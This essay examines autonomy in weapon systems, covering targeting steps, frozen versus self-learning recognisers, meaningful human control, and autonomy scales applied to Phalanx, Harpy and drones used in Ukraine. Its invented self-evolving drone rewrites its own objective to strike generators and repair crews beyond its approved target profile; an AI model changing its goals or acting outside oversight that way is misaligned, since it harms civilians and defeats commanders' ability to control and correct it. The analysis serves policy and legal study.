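# Autonomy levels in weapon systems, from human supervision to self-improvement, and the limits of human control

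## What it means for a weapon to choose its target, and to change how it chooses

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. Armed forces have owned such weapons for decades. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (Boulanin, 2016), a primer for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists examples including guns that defend ships against incoming missiles, torpedoes that wait for the sound of a submarine, and the Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and attacks whatever matches a signature in its memory. As the Turkish outlet Anews pointed out in a November 2026 explainer, some autonomous weapons do not rely on artificial intelligence, and some military drones leave every targeting decision to a human operator. Autonomous weapons differ from other weapons in that the person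 who activates one may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when or where.

A newer concern is that a weapon with learning software might keep changing how it picks targets after its makers have tested it and a government has approved it. In public debate, people often treat the two concerns as one, although a weapon can raise either without the other.

The example drone is an invented loitering drone that cruises at 40 metres per second and carries several small guided munitions. A commander draws a 10 km by 10 km box on a map and sends the drone to spend 60 minutes searching it for air-defence vehicles, the trucks and tracked vehicles that carry radars and anti-aircraft missiles. A radio link connects the drone to an operator, but the enemy may jam it. In an hour the drone flies 144 km. Not counting turns, that is enough for about 14 parallel lanes some 700 m apart, so the drone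 can sweep the whole box roughly once. It flies 400 m in the ten seconds an operator might need to look at a picture and answer, and 12 km during a five-minute loss of the link.

### The steps of an attack

Planners divide an attack into steps, which makes it easier to see where software can replace people. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces the best-known list to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that it would become possible early in the next century to find, fix or track, and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* now describes all six steps. They reduce to five (find, identify, select, engage, assess) if tracking counts as part of identification.

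Finding means detecting something that could be a target. Commanders specify beforehand which kinds of target to look for and where. On the example drone, a receiver picks up radar pulses from the north-east corner of the box, and a camera turns towards their source.

Identifying an object means establishing what it is and where it is, precisely enough to attack it. The Air Force calls this step "fix". Its doctrine separates three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of platform it is, and, where possible, what it intends to do. Software can often identify a vehicle's type from its shape and emissions, but a picture of a parked launcher doesn't show whether its crew intends to surrender. Sensors must also keep tracking the object, and if they lose it, the staff may have to repeat the "fix" step or even the "find" step before it.

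Selecting a target involves more human judgement than any other step. Under the Air Force's procedure, which calls this step "target", staff decide what effect they want and which weapon should produce it. They check the object against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a force's directives on when and how it may fight). They also estimate the harm to civilians and obtain approval. This can be the longest step.

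To engage, staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to the weapon's operator, who must receive and understand it. In the last step, assessment, staff use sensors to check the result and decide whether to recommend a second attack.

Software can take over any one of these steps, and which one matters a good deal. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that letting software track a vehicle a person has already identified is much less fraught than letting software find the target and having a person track it afterwards. Steps also merge when one machine carries both the sensor and the weapon. The US Air Force notes that an armed remotely piloted aircraft may complete the find and fix steps almost simultaneously, and may go through the target and engage steps without a lengthy approval process.

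An autonomous weapon completes this merger. No staff officer runs the selection step when the example drone meets a vehicle 40 minutes into its flight. People had to make any checks before launch, when they chose the box, the hour and the target profile (the set of sensor signatures the weapon treats as a target). The no-strike list becomes a set of coordinates in the drone's memory. If a field hospital moves into the box at minute 30 while the enemy is jamming the link, the list is wrong and nobody can correct it.

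### Hand-written rules and trained models

Each step that software takes over follows the same cycle, which Boulanin calls sense, decide and act. Sensors collect data, a program works out a response, and a motor or a weapon carries it out. The response may follow from a rule that a programmer wrote. Boulanin's example is a landmine whose only rule is to detonate if the weight on it is between X and Y kilograms.

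Nobody can write such a sentence for "looks like an air-defence vehicle", because vehicles stand at odd angles, under nets and in rain. Engineers therefore use machine learning. They collect and label a large number of pictures, then run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's answers match the labels. People choose the examples and the procedure, but they don't write the rule that results.

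One formula covers both cases. Let x be the sensor reading, w the numbers inside the model (its weights) and t a threshold. The software computes a score f(x, w), and the weapon attacks if

f(x, w) ≥ t.

People set the landmine's rule entirely by hand, whereas training sets w in the drone's recogniser and people set only t. Once the engineers stop the training and freeze w and t, the model is as fixed as the landmine's rule and gives the same picture the same score on every flight. An exception is software that picks among options at random, which Boulanin describes as rare where safety is critical.

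A fixed model can still be unpredictable. A person cannot read a rule from its very large set of weights as they can with a landmine, so it is hard to know how the model will score a picture unlike those in its training. Boulanin cites a study in which a change to a photograph that was too small for the human eye to notice could lead the software to label a lion as a library.

Planning is also easy to mistake for learning. The control system of the Meteor air-to-air missile, another of Boulanin's examples, works out the quickest and most efficient route to its target. The route can differ on every flight, but the system computes it by the same rule each time.

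### Who decides, and who can change the rule

Two questions about any weapon now come apart. Who decides the engagement, a person or the software? And who can change the decision rule: only people, between uses, or also the weapon itself while it is in use? ("Decides" is shorthand here. Lundgren and Wood insist that machines execute processes and make no decisions in a moral or legal sense.)

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's general definition of AI, quoted in *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes a system's autonomy from its "adaptiveness after deployment", and systems can vary in both. Lundgren and Wood make the same distinction for weapons. Their scheme lists a weapon's ability to rewrite its programming or goals separately from the attack steps it performs alone.

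Other scholars have put both abilities into a single definition. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard (2022) define an autonomous weapon as one that can change its own internal states to reach a goal and may also be able to change its "transition rules", the rules that take it from one state to the next. Lundgren and Wood object that this settles the legal debate by definition. They argue that a weapon that learns in use could almost certainly not pass the tests states must run before fielding it, so a definition that includes learning would make every autonomous weapon unlawful from the start. The objection is somewhat overstated, because Taddeo and Blanchard make the ability to change rules optional. But combining the two questions is still a problem, because a reader could no longer tell whether a critic objects to a weapon choosing targets without a person or to it changing the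 rules by which it chooses.

At one extreme is the landmine, which goes off without any person deciding when, by a rule that never changes. The opposite case would be software that suggests targets to a drone pilot and retrains itself during the mission on the pilot's acceptances and refusals. That weapon is not autonomous, because the pilot approves every shot, but its suggestions come from a rule that no one has tested in its present form.

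The example drone comes in three versions, all of which attack without a person's approval.

Engineers trained the pre-set version's recogniser on pictures and radar recordings of air-defence vehicles, then froze it. This version is a pre-set task system, one whose decision rule, whether hand-written or learned, stays fixed during use.

The self-optimising version adjusts its own rule from experience to meet an objective set by people, such as destroying the most air-defence vehicles per munition. Suppose its first two munitions hit inflatable decoys with no engine heat. The software then gives more weight to heat, and the third munition finds a real launcher. The same adjustment also lowers the score of a real launcher with a cold engine and raises the score of a warm lorry. Because the software learns from assessment, the last step of the attack, mistaking a burning lorry on camera for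 a burning launcher would affect its next selection.

The self-evolving version can also change its objective, structure or learning method without a person approving each change. It might replace "destroy air-defence vehicles" with "keep the box free of radar signals". Generators and repair crews would then count as targets, although nobody put them in the target profile. No fielded weapon is publicly known to rewrite its own goals or design. The case for taking this version seriously rests on theory and on civilian AI systems. The term "self-improving weapon" covers both self-optimising and self-evolving weapons.

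| System | Who decides each engagement | What can change during use, without a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | The mechanism, once armed | Nothing |
| Learning aid for a drone pilot (invented) | The pilot | The weights behind the suggestions |
| Example drone, pre-set | Software | Nothing |
| Example drone, self-optimising | Software | The weights w and the threshold t |
| Example drone, self-evolving | Software | Also the objective, the structure f and the learning method |

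While the radio link works, an operator can watch the drone and halt an attack, which puts the drone in a different official category from an unsupervised weapon. When the enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer halt the attack or, with the two self-improving versions, see how the rule for choosing targets is changing.

### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, whatever states may add in the treaty talks now under way. Three of its duties recur throughout the debate. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take all feasible steps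 to spare civilians, both in planning an attack and in carrying it out.

A good target profile can partly meet the duty of distinction, at least for objects as distinctive as air-defence vehicles. Proportionality depends on the vehicle's surroundings and the military value of destroying it at that time, which a profile of the vehicle does not capture. The drone's recogniser gives nearly the same score to a launcher in an empty field and the same launcher beside a school. Boulanin thought it debatable whether proportionality and precaution could, or should, ever be put in a form that a computer can reason with.

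### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" for what people must keep when software selects and engages targets. The principle is that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and therefore morally responsible for them. It won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required of an engineer or a commander. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to develop a theory of it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They built on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

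On this account, having a human somewhere in the process is not enough for human control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the attack but does not control it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the facts or the reasons had been different. They illustrate failure with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and never seemed to err. It was responding to the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A target recogniser trained only on images of launchers in the desert may likewise be responding to the sand.

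The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. In the paper's example, nobody satisfies the condition even though everyone acts in good faith: the programmers know the weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon.

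Scholars disagree over whether control requires a person to approve each attack shortly before it happens. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that it does. Mark Roorda has replied that a commander who follows a proper targeting procedure before launch keeps enough control, even with no operator at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close in time to the effect, but they doubt that commanders can currently do what he assumes. Drawing on a list by the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, they say a commander would have to judge, among other things, how well the weapon can comply with the law in that battlespace, whether anyone could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

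Control in this sense does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers, and uses it anyway for military advantage, meets both conditions. The attack is a crime, and the commander is clearly responsible for it.

Hepworth and colleagues find the concept too narrow for armed forces. They argue that it presumes machines with little autonomy and an operator who micromanages them. They would replace it with "meaningful human command", under which a commander sets the purpose and limits and leaves the machine to work within them, much as officers do with trusted subordinates. The criticism applies more to Asaro's version than to that of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who don't require a person to be involved in every shot. The UN expert group on these weapons has moved to another phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

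When a weapon's decision rule changes, the weapon can meet one of the two conditions better and the other worse. If the self-optimising drone learns to ignore decoys, its behaviour matches its commander's reasons more closely than it did at take-off, so tracking improves. The same adjustment makes tracing worse, because the engineer understood only the weights the drone had on the ground.

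## Scales that rank weapons by autonomy

Engineers ranked the division of work between people and machines decades before diplomats began to argue about autonomous weapons. The best-known ranking comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of how people can steer underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Its ten levels describe how a person and a computer share one decision. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens reworded them in 2000, and later writers mostly use that version. In paraphrase it runs:

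| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
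| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

For a weapon, the boundary between levels 5 and 6 matters most, because it determines whether an attack goes ahead when the operator doesn't answer. If the enemy jams the example drone's radio link, a level-5 drone holds its fire until the link returns, but a level-6 drone attacks whatever its recogniser accepts. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person learns after the attack. That information can't prevent the attack, but it affects whether staff can assess the strike and correct the next one.

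Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the list more seriously than he expected. A weapon rarely has a single level, which is one weakness of the list. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore applied the levels separately to four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. These correspond roughly to finding, identifying, selecting and engaging a target. Designers would set a level for each stage, judging it first by its effects on the people involved, such as on their workload or grasp of the situation, and then by the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision. Where errors could have serious consequences, the three researchers were more wary of automating the choice of action than the gathering of information.

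A fighter pilot firing at an aircraft too distant to see shows why the stages matter. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes such an attack. A computer identifies the possible target, usually from radar data, and the pilot has no image of it. The pilot considers its height, its speed and any signal identifying it as friendly, then decides whether to fire. The missile steers itself. Automation is therefore high in gathering information and in the missile's final flight, but low in the decision to fire, although the pilot bases that decision largely on facts that a computer supplied.

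The Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems framework (ALFUS), which a working group led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed in the 2000s, rates machines on three axes. These are the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment, and independence from people, meaning how little a machine needs its operator. A robot that crosses an empty car park alone rates high on independence but low on the other two axes.

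Combining several ratings into one score can hide how weapons differ. Suppose one machine rates 3 for mission, 4 for environment and 8 for independence, and another rates 7, 6 and 2. Both average 5, although the first does a simple task almost unattended and the second does a hard task under close direction. A lawyer could not determine from the average whether a person chose the target.

### In, on and out of the loop

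Human Rights Watch popularised a simpler scheme in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. With a human "in the loop", a weapon uses force only on a person's command. With a human "on the loop", it selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can override it. With a human "out of the loop", it selects and attacks targets without any human input.

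Scharre and Horowitz use the same three terms but tie them to one function, the selection and engagement of specific targets. They argue that the terms mean little unless they refer to a function. For example, no human is in the loop of either a toaster once it is on or a landmine once it is armed.

Even with the function fixed, the middle category is hard to define. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but supervised it too little to make a difference. Scharre and Horowitz class air-defence systems as on the loop, while conceding that operators may not be able to stop a wrong engagement in time. Operators can still stop the next one, however. The disagreement is over whether supervision must protect each target or only limit how many mistakes a weapon can make.

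Officials also use the loop terms in ways that don't match either scheme. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, reports that US targeting doctrine revised in April describes current systems as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions. Under the doctrine, these would give way to systems in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring", and the speed of future war may require completely autonomous ones. Initiating an action is a looser requirement than choosing a specific target, because a commander who switches on an air-defence gun initiates an action without choosing which missiles it will hit. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That is hard to reconcile with guns and missiles that have selected incoming threats by themselves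 since the 1980s, unless "AI" excludes the older software that runs them.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, divided the person's role more finely. At his level 1, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At level 2, a program lists targets and a person chooses among them. At level 3, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At level 4, the person has a limited time to veto the program's selection. At level 5, the program selects and attacks with no human involvement.

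Sharkey's list clearly draws on the ten levels, but it drops the distinctions about reporting and adds a requirement that the person deliberate. He accepted level 1, and accepted level 2 only if the operator has the time and information to think about each target. He rejected level 3 because of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept what a computer recommends. The operator at level 3 approves or rejects a single suggestion, much like the person who presses a button by reflex in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of control. On this view, a weapon that needs a person's approval before every shot can still be outside meaningful human control.

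### The categories in US policy

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses three categories. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon onto its target, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. An autonomous weapon, as before, can select and engage targets by itself.

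The remaining category, operator-supervised autonomous weapons, is a subset of autonomous weapons. These weapons must allow an operator to intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The department therefore classes a supervised gun as autonomous even if a person watches it the whole time it operates. Because the standard of supervision is based on the damage done, a weapon could meet it despite hitting one wrong target before the operator stops it.

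*Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* records that the 2012 edition of the directive used the terms "human operator" and "human-supervised" weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new edition removes "human" from the definition. The 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change has less effect than it might appear to.

The department's examples of a specific target group are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. The department excludes a general class of targets, and even a specific model of tank. A commander who orders a strike on four launchers that a patrol has just photographed has selected a specific group, but an order to attack "air-defence vehicles" names only a class and leaves the example drone to select the targets.

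A weapon's category can also depend on how its crew uses it. The department counts a "fire and forget" missile that finds its target after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew uses it in a way that maximises the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when the seeker switches on. For example, a crew might fire at a launcher it has just seen, from one minute's flying time away. At 10 metres per second, the launcher could move up to 600 metres in that time, so it would be somewhere in a circle of about 1.1 square kilometres. If the crew knows that no other military vehicle is in or near that circle, it has a fair idea of what the missile will hit. If the same seeker and software were on the example drone, with 100 square kilometres to search for an hour, the weapon would be autonomous. Scharre and Horowitz therefore advise analysts to study the doctrine for using a weapon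 as well as its technical specifications.

### Four weapons on four scales

Phalanx is a US Navy gun that shoots at missiles approaching a ship, and Harpy is the loitering drone from the previous section that attacks radars. The third weapon in the table is a small drone with terminal guidance. Its pilot picks a vehicle on the screen, and software steers the drone into it even if the radio link fails. The ten-level column rates only the choice to attack a target.

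| Weapon | Ten levels | Loop | Sharkey | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic mode | 6 or 7 | On | 4 or 5 | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Harpy | 10 | Out | 5 | Autonomous |
| Drone with terminal guidance | 1 | In | 1 | Semi-autonomous |
| Example drone, link working | 6 | On | 4 | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Example drone, link jammed | 7 | Out | 5 | Autonomous, operator-supervised by design |

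Phalanx can be at level 6 or 7 of the ten, depending on whether a sailor has time to veto the first shot. If the sailor can recognise a mistake and press a switch before the gun fires, the gun is at level 6. If not, it is at level 7, and the sailor can only stop later shots. The same gun's rating can change with the distance at which the radar detects the missile. Its US category doesn't change, because the department allows for intervention after the first shot.

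Harpy has the highest rating on both numbered scales, since nobody approves or can veto its target. It reaches level 10 of 10 because it destroys itself in the attack and makes no report, not because its software is sophisticated. Under the department's definition, a person who chooses radars as the target has not selected Harpy's target, because radars in general are a class.

The drone with terminal guidance would have a much higher rating if the ten-level column covered the final flight, which software carries out alone. The loop terms and the US categories do not count that flight, because a person has already chosen the vehicle by then. On Sharkey's scale, the drone is at level 1 if the pilot chooses the vehicle and at level 3 if the pilot merely approves a box that the software has drawn around it. Under US policy it is semi-autonomous in both cases, as long as the pilot really controls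 the selection. The boundary that matters most to Sharkey, between choosing a target and approving one, therefore falls within a single US category.

The disagreement over the example drone is about what to classify. The loop terms describe what a person can do at a given moment, so the drone moves from on the loop to out of the loop when the jamming starts. The US definition of a supervised weapon depends on what its makers designed it to allow. On a literal reading, the jammed drone still counts as supervised although nobody can supervise it. On the ten-level scale, the drone drops only to level 7 because, unlike Harpy, it survives its attacks and can report them when the link returns.

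A level 6 drone may also operate at level 7 in practice, even while the link works. If the software waits only four seconds between selecting a vehicle and releasing a munition, and the operator needs ten to answer, the operator cannot veto the release in time.

### Whether levels are worth keeping

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, recommended that the department abandon levels of autonomy. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, argued that the search for definitions had used up time and money without helping anyone build a better system. Levels encourage designers to focus on the machine alone, although results depend on how people and machines work together. A system also performs many functions at once, and how it shares each one with people may change from minute to minute. The example drone navigates alone for the whole hour, but in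 one minute it asks for help with an unclear image and in another it loses contact with its operator.

The board wanted designers to answer questions instead of assigning a level: which decisions the machine makes and which people make at each rank, how that division changes over a mission, and what the designer gives up by choosing it. This approach suits engineers and gives a programme manager far more to work with than the instruction "build a level-6 drone".

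Scharre and Horowitz also reject a single scale, because they think "autonomy" refers to three separate things. The first is the relationship between the person and the machine, which the loop terms describe. The second is the machine's complexity, which people describe with words such as "automatic" (a tripwire), "automated" (a programmable thermostat) and "autonomous" (a machine that directs or teaches itself). The third is the type of decision that the machine takes over, which is why a landmine is far more dangerous than a toaster even though the two are equally simple and equally unattended.

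The three vary independently. A more capable recogniser can help a missile hit a tank while a person still selects which tank to attack. Conversely, an armed force can remove the operator from a very crude weapon. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that one should always ask which function is autonomous, and they cite a NATO policy document that recommended speaking of autonomous functions rather than autonomous vehicles.

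Commanders and lawyers can accept all this and still need categories, because an officer must know whether a rule applies to a weapon before using it. The US directive requires special approval for some kinds of weapon, and staff could not tell which ones from a set of open design questions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, warns that people who confuse the categories risk dangerous oversights when they deploy a weapon. Tan would keep the scheme and tighten its definitions.

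Loose terms also cause practical problems. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon officials, argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (2026) that this year's public break between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic arose partly from a difference in terms. Anthropic's chief executive spoke of "fully autonomous weapons", while the Pentagon uses "autonomous weapon systems". The Pentagon's term is broader and covers the operator-supervised guns that navies have used for decades, so two people can appear to disagree about a policy when they have different weapons in mind.

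Horowitz and Kahn want lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is, whereas most ask whether it is autonomous. Their 2026 article describes autonomy as a spectrum. This is compatible with the three dimensions Horowitz set out in 2015, because the article considers only one function, selecting and engaging targets, and measures how much discretion a weapon has in performing it. The article treats weapons separately from the decision-support software that recommends targets to commanders at an earlier stage. A weapon can therefore have a modest rating even when software did most of the choosing, for example if a program picks the target, a busy officer approves it, and a semi-autonomous missile strikes it.

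The board's argument is strongest against using a level as a design goal or as a summary of a whole system, but it is weak against a legal category that names one function and draws a boundary within it, as the US definitions do. Such a boundary always divides a continuum, and the jammed drone shows that it can fall in an odd place. That is a reason to rewrite the definition of supervision, for instance by requiring a working link, rather than to abandon it.

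### Scales that include self-change

If an engineer replaced the example drone's frozen software with the self-optimising or self-evolving version, the drone would still fit the same two rows in the table of weapons. The operator would have the same link, the same few seconds and the same veto. The ten levels, the loop terms, Sharkey's list and the US categories all rank weapons by what a person does during an attack, not by whether the weapon still follows the rule that its testers approved.

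Scharre and Horowitz come closer, since they put self-learning at the upper end of their complexity axis. But complexity and self-change are different properties. One of their own examples of a self-learning machine is the Nest thermostat, which adjusts to its owners' habits. The pre-set drone's recogniser is far more complex but has not changed since its engineers froze it, so complexity would mislead a weapon reviewer looking for systems that change themselves.

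In 1990, Bernard Zeigler, a specialist in computer modelling and simulation, proposed a scale that ranks systems by what they can change. A system at the lowest level achieves objectives that people have set, using models they have supplied. A system at the middle level can adapt to major changes in its surroundings by reconfiguring its own structure, which requires knowledge of the alternatives. A system at the highest level develops its own objectives and builds new models to pursue them.

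The highest level of Zeigler's scale matches the self-evolving drone when it replaces its own objective. The middle level is harder to place. If the drone can only switch between a summer and a winter recogniser, both frozen and tested, it is still a pre-set task system with a more elaborate rule. If it can assemble a structure nobody has examined, it is self-evolving even though its objective stays the same. The scale also has no obvious place for the self-optimising drone, which changes neither its structure nor its objective.

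A more recent scale mixes the two questions. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026), in *ARYA*, set out six levels for an AI system that their company, ARYA Labs, sells to industries ranging from drug manufacturing to oil production:

| Level | What the system may do | Person's role |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Nothing by itself | Operator |
| A2 | Propose an action | Decision-maker |
| A3 | Propose, then act after approval | Approver |
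| A4 | Act, then notify a person | Monitor |
| A5 | Act within set constraints | Supervisor |
| A6 | Modify itself, subject to formal verification | Auditor |

At A6 the system is self-evolving, meaning it may alter its architecture, algorithms and parameters without a person approving each change. Formal verification means that software must first prove mathematically that the modified program keeps certain properties. The proof can cover only properties that someone has written as precise conditions, which is easy to do for "never fly outside these coordinates" but not for "never cause excessive civilian harm".

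In levels A1 to A5, a person proposes, approves or watches, much as in the earlier scales. A6 introduces a different subject, the system's ability to change itself. The scale has no separate level for a system that rewrites itself but needs a person's approval for every action in the world, or for one that acts entirely alone by a fixed rule. Harpy would fit at A5. The learning aid for a drone pilot could be A3 for its actions and A6 for its software, if it could also change its own structure.

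ARYA is a general scale for AI systems and was not designed to rank weapons, but its developers describe a use in defence. They report a version for guidance systems in which fixed physics equations do all the calculations needed for interception, while three machine-learning models only advise a human operator. This version runs at A3, a setting the customer can adjust. These claims all come from the developers, who are inconsistent even about how widely customers use the product. In the paper's introduction, they put the number of industries with a version in production at three in one paragraph and at seven shortly afterwards. The scale is better evidence of how a company thinks about self-modification than of what any system can safely do.

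A table with the person's role on one axis and the kind of self-change on the other avoids the problem because it keeps the two separate, as Lundgren and Wood do. Every entry in the two right-hand columns of the table below is invented.

| Person's role | Pre-set | Self-optimising | Self-evolving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects each target or specific group (semi-autonomous weapon) | Drone with terminal guidance | Pilot's targeting aid that adjusts its weights during the mission | Targeting aid that also changes the objective behind its suggestions |
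| Can watch and halt an engagement (human-supervised autonomous weapon) | Phalanx; example drone with its link working | Example drone that learns to discount decoys, link working | Example drone that adds generators to its targets, link working |
| Cannot halt an engagement (autonomous weapon without working supervision) | Harpy; landmine | The drone that discounts decoys, link jammed | The drone that adds generators, link jammed |

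The enemy can instantly move the example drone down a row by jamming its radio link. The drone's column depends on what its makers have allowed the software to alter. A commander can therefore find the row by checking the radio, but has to rely on the engineers to know the column.

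## Weapons that carry out pre-set tasks under human supervision

Before a pre-set autonomous weapon starts work, people choose what counts as a target, where the weapon may look for one, and for how long. The software then compares sensor data with the target description it was given. Every autonomous weapon publicly known to be in service works this way, including the newest drones over Ukraine. Their makers may retrain the software between flights, but no evidence has emerged that any of these drones learns during flight.

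### How a weapon matches a target

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, as summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a target profile. Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen examined this method in a larger SIPRI study in 2017. Target-recognition software dates from the 1970s, and when they wrote, it still worked by matching a signature to a template in the weapon's library. It relied on simple features, usually recognising tanks by shape and height, submarines by sound, and missiles by speed or radio emissions. If several objects matched at once, the software ranked them by criteria that people had also fixed in advance.

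Phalanx, the US Navy's gun against incoming missiles, has one of the simplest target profiles. Its radar tracks an object, and the control system checks whether the object is getting closer, whether it could still turn far enough to hit the ship, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum. If the object meets all three criteria and the crew has put the gun in automatic mode, the gun fires. None of these checks distinguishes friendly objects from hostile ones, so a friendly jet flying fast and straight at the ship could pass them all. The crew has to protect friendly aircraft in other ways, above all by choosing when to switch the gun to automatic mode.

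The range of targets a weapon can safely be set to attack depends on its surroundings. At sea, Phalanx can attack fast boats as well as incoming projectiles. Its land-based counterpart, Centurion, fires only at incoming projectiles, and Boulanin and Verbruggen think this is because the risk of hitting the wrong target is greater on land.

Harpy searches for its target far from anyone who could check that it has identified the target correctly. Its users therefore depend on the area, loitering time and target category (radars) they set before launch. A radar's signal is distinctive, and few civilian objects emit anything similar. But the signal doesn't show what is near the radar, and Harpy has no signal to match if the radar's crew switches it off.

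People are harder to recognise than radars. In 2017 robotic sentry guns, which guard borders and bases, were the only weapons in the SIPRI study whose software was designed to detect people. The software could identify an object as a person but could not determine whether that person was a soldier. One retired model, Samsung's SGR-A1, could also recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender.

A looser target profile misses fewer targets but accepts more false ones. Suppose the example drone's box holds 10 air-defence vehicles and 200 civilian lorries. With a strict threshold, the recogniser accepts 7 of the vehicles and 1 per cent of the lorries, so 2 of its 9 matches are wrong. With a looser threshold, it accepts 9 of the vehicles and 10 per cent of the lorries, so 20 of its 29 matches are wrong. Weather and terrain can have a similar effect even when the threshold stays the same. Boulanin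 and Verbruggen cite a review that found many more false detections in poor weather and against cluttered backgrounds.

### What armed forces have fielded

By April 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen had listed 381 military systems with some autonomous function, 175 of them armed. In 154 systems, software did at least part of the targeting. In 50 of these, it only advised an operator, who decided whether to fire, while 49 could engage targets without a person. For another 31, public information did not show which was the case. At least 89 countries owned automatic air-defence systems. Most of the weapons that could find and attack targets on their own were defensive, and loitering weapons such as Harpy were the only offensive kind known to do so. The study excluded guided munitions such as torpedoes and cruise missiles, so its count of 49 is not a world total.

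Those figures are now out of date, and so is the study's finding that machine learning for target recognition had not left the laboratory. Ukraine's armed forces bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half of one per cent of the roughly two million made that year, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). The article draws on a March 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. By the time of that report, the software's average recognition range in combat had grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre.

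Most of these drones use terminal guidance. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which its reporter watched in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot steered with a control stick and selected an old car that a colleague was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on his monitor showed that the software had locked on, he let go of the stick and the drone flew itself to the car. Its onboard neural network, trained on hours of combat footage, recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects, and the software can take over for the last 500 metres.

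Jamming explains much of the demand for autonomous guidance. It is often heavy near the target, and a drone that needs its pilot all the way to impact is lost if the link fails there. CSIS found that autonomous guidance raised hit rates from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, so that one or two drones are often enough where eight or nine were needed before. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not a controlled trial. The Fourth Law, the company behind the Lupynis, claims a smaller improvement of two to five times for its own module.

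Although US policy classes such a drone as semi-autonomous, human control ends earlier than it does with a piloted drone. At 25 metres per second, the last 500 metres take 20 seconds. If a child gets into the car during that time and the enemy is jamming the link, the pilot cannot call off the attack.

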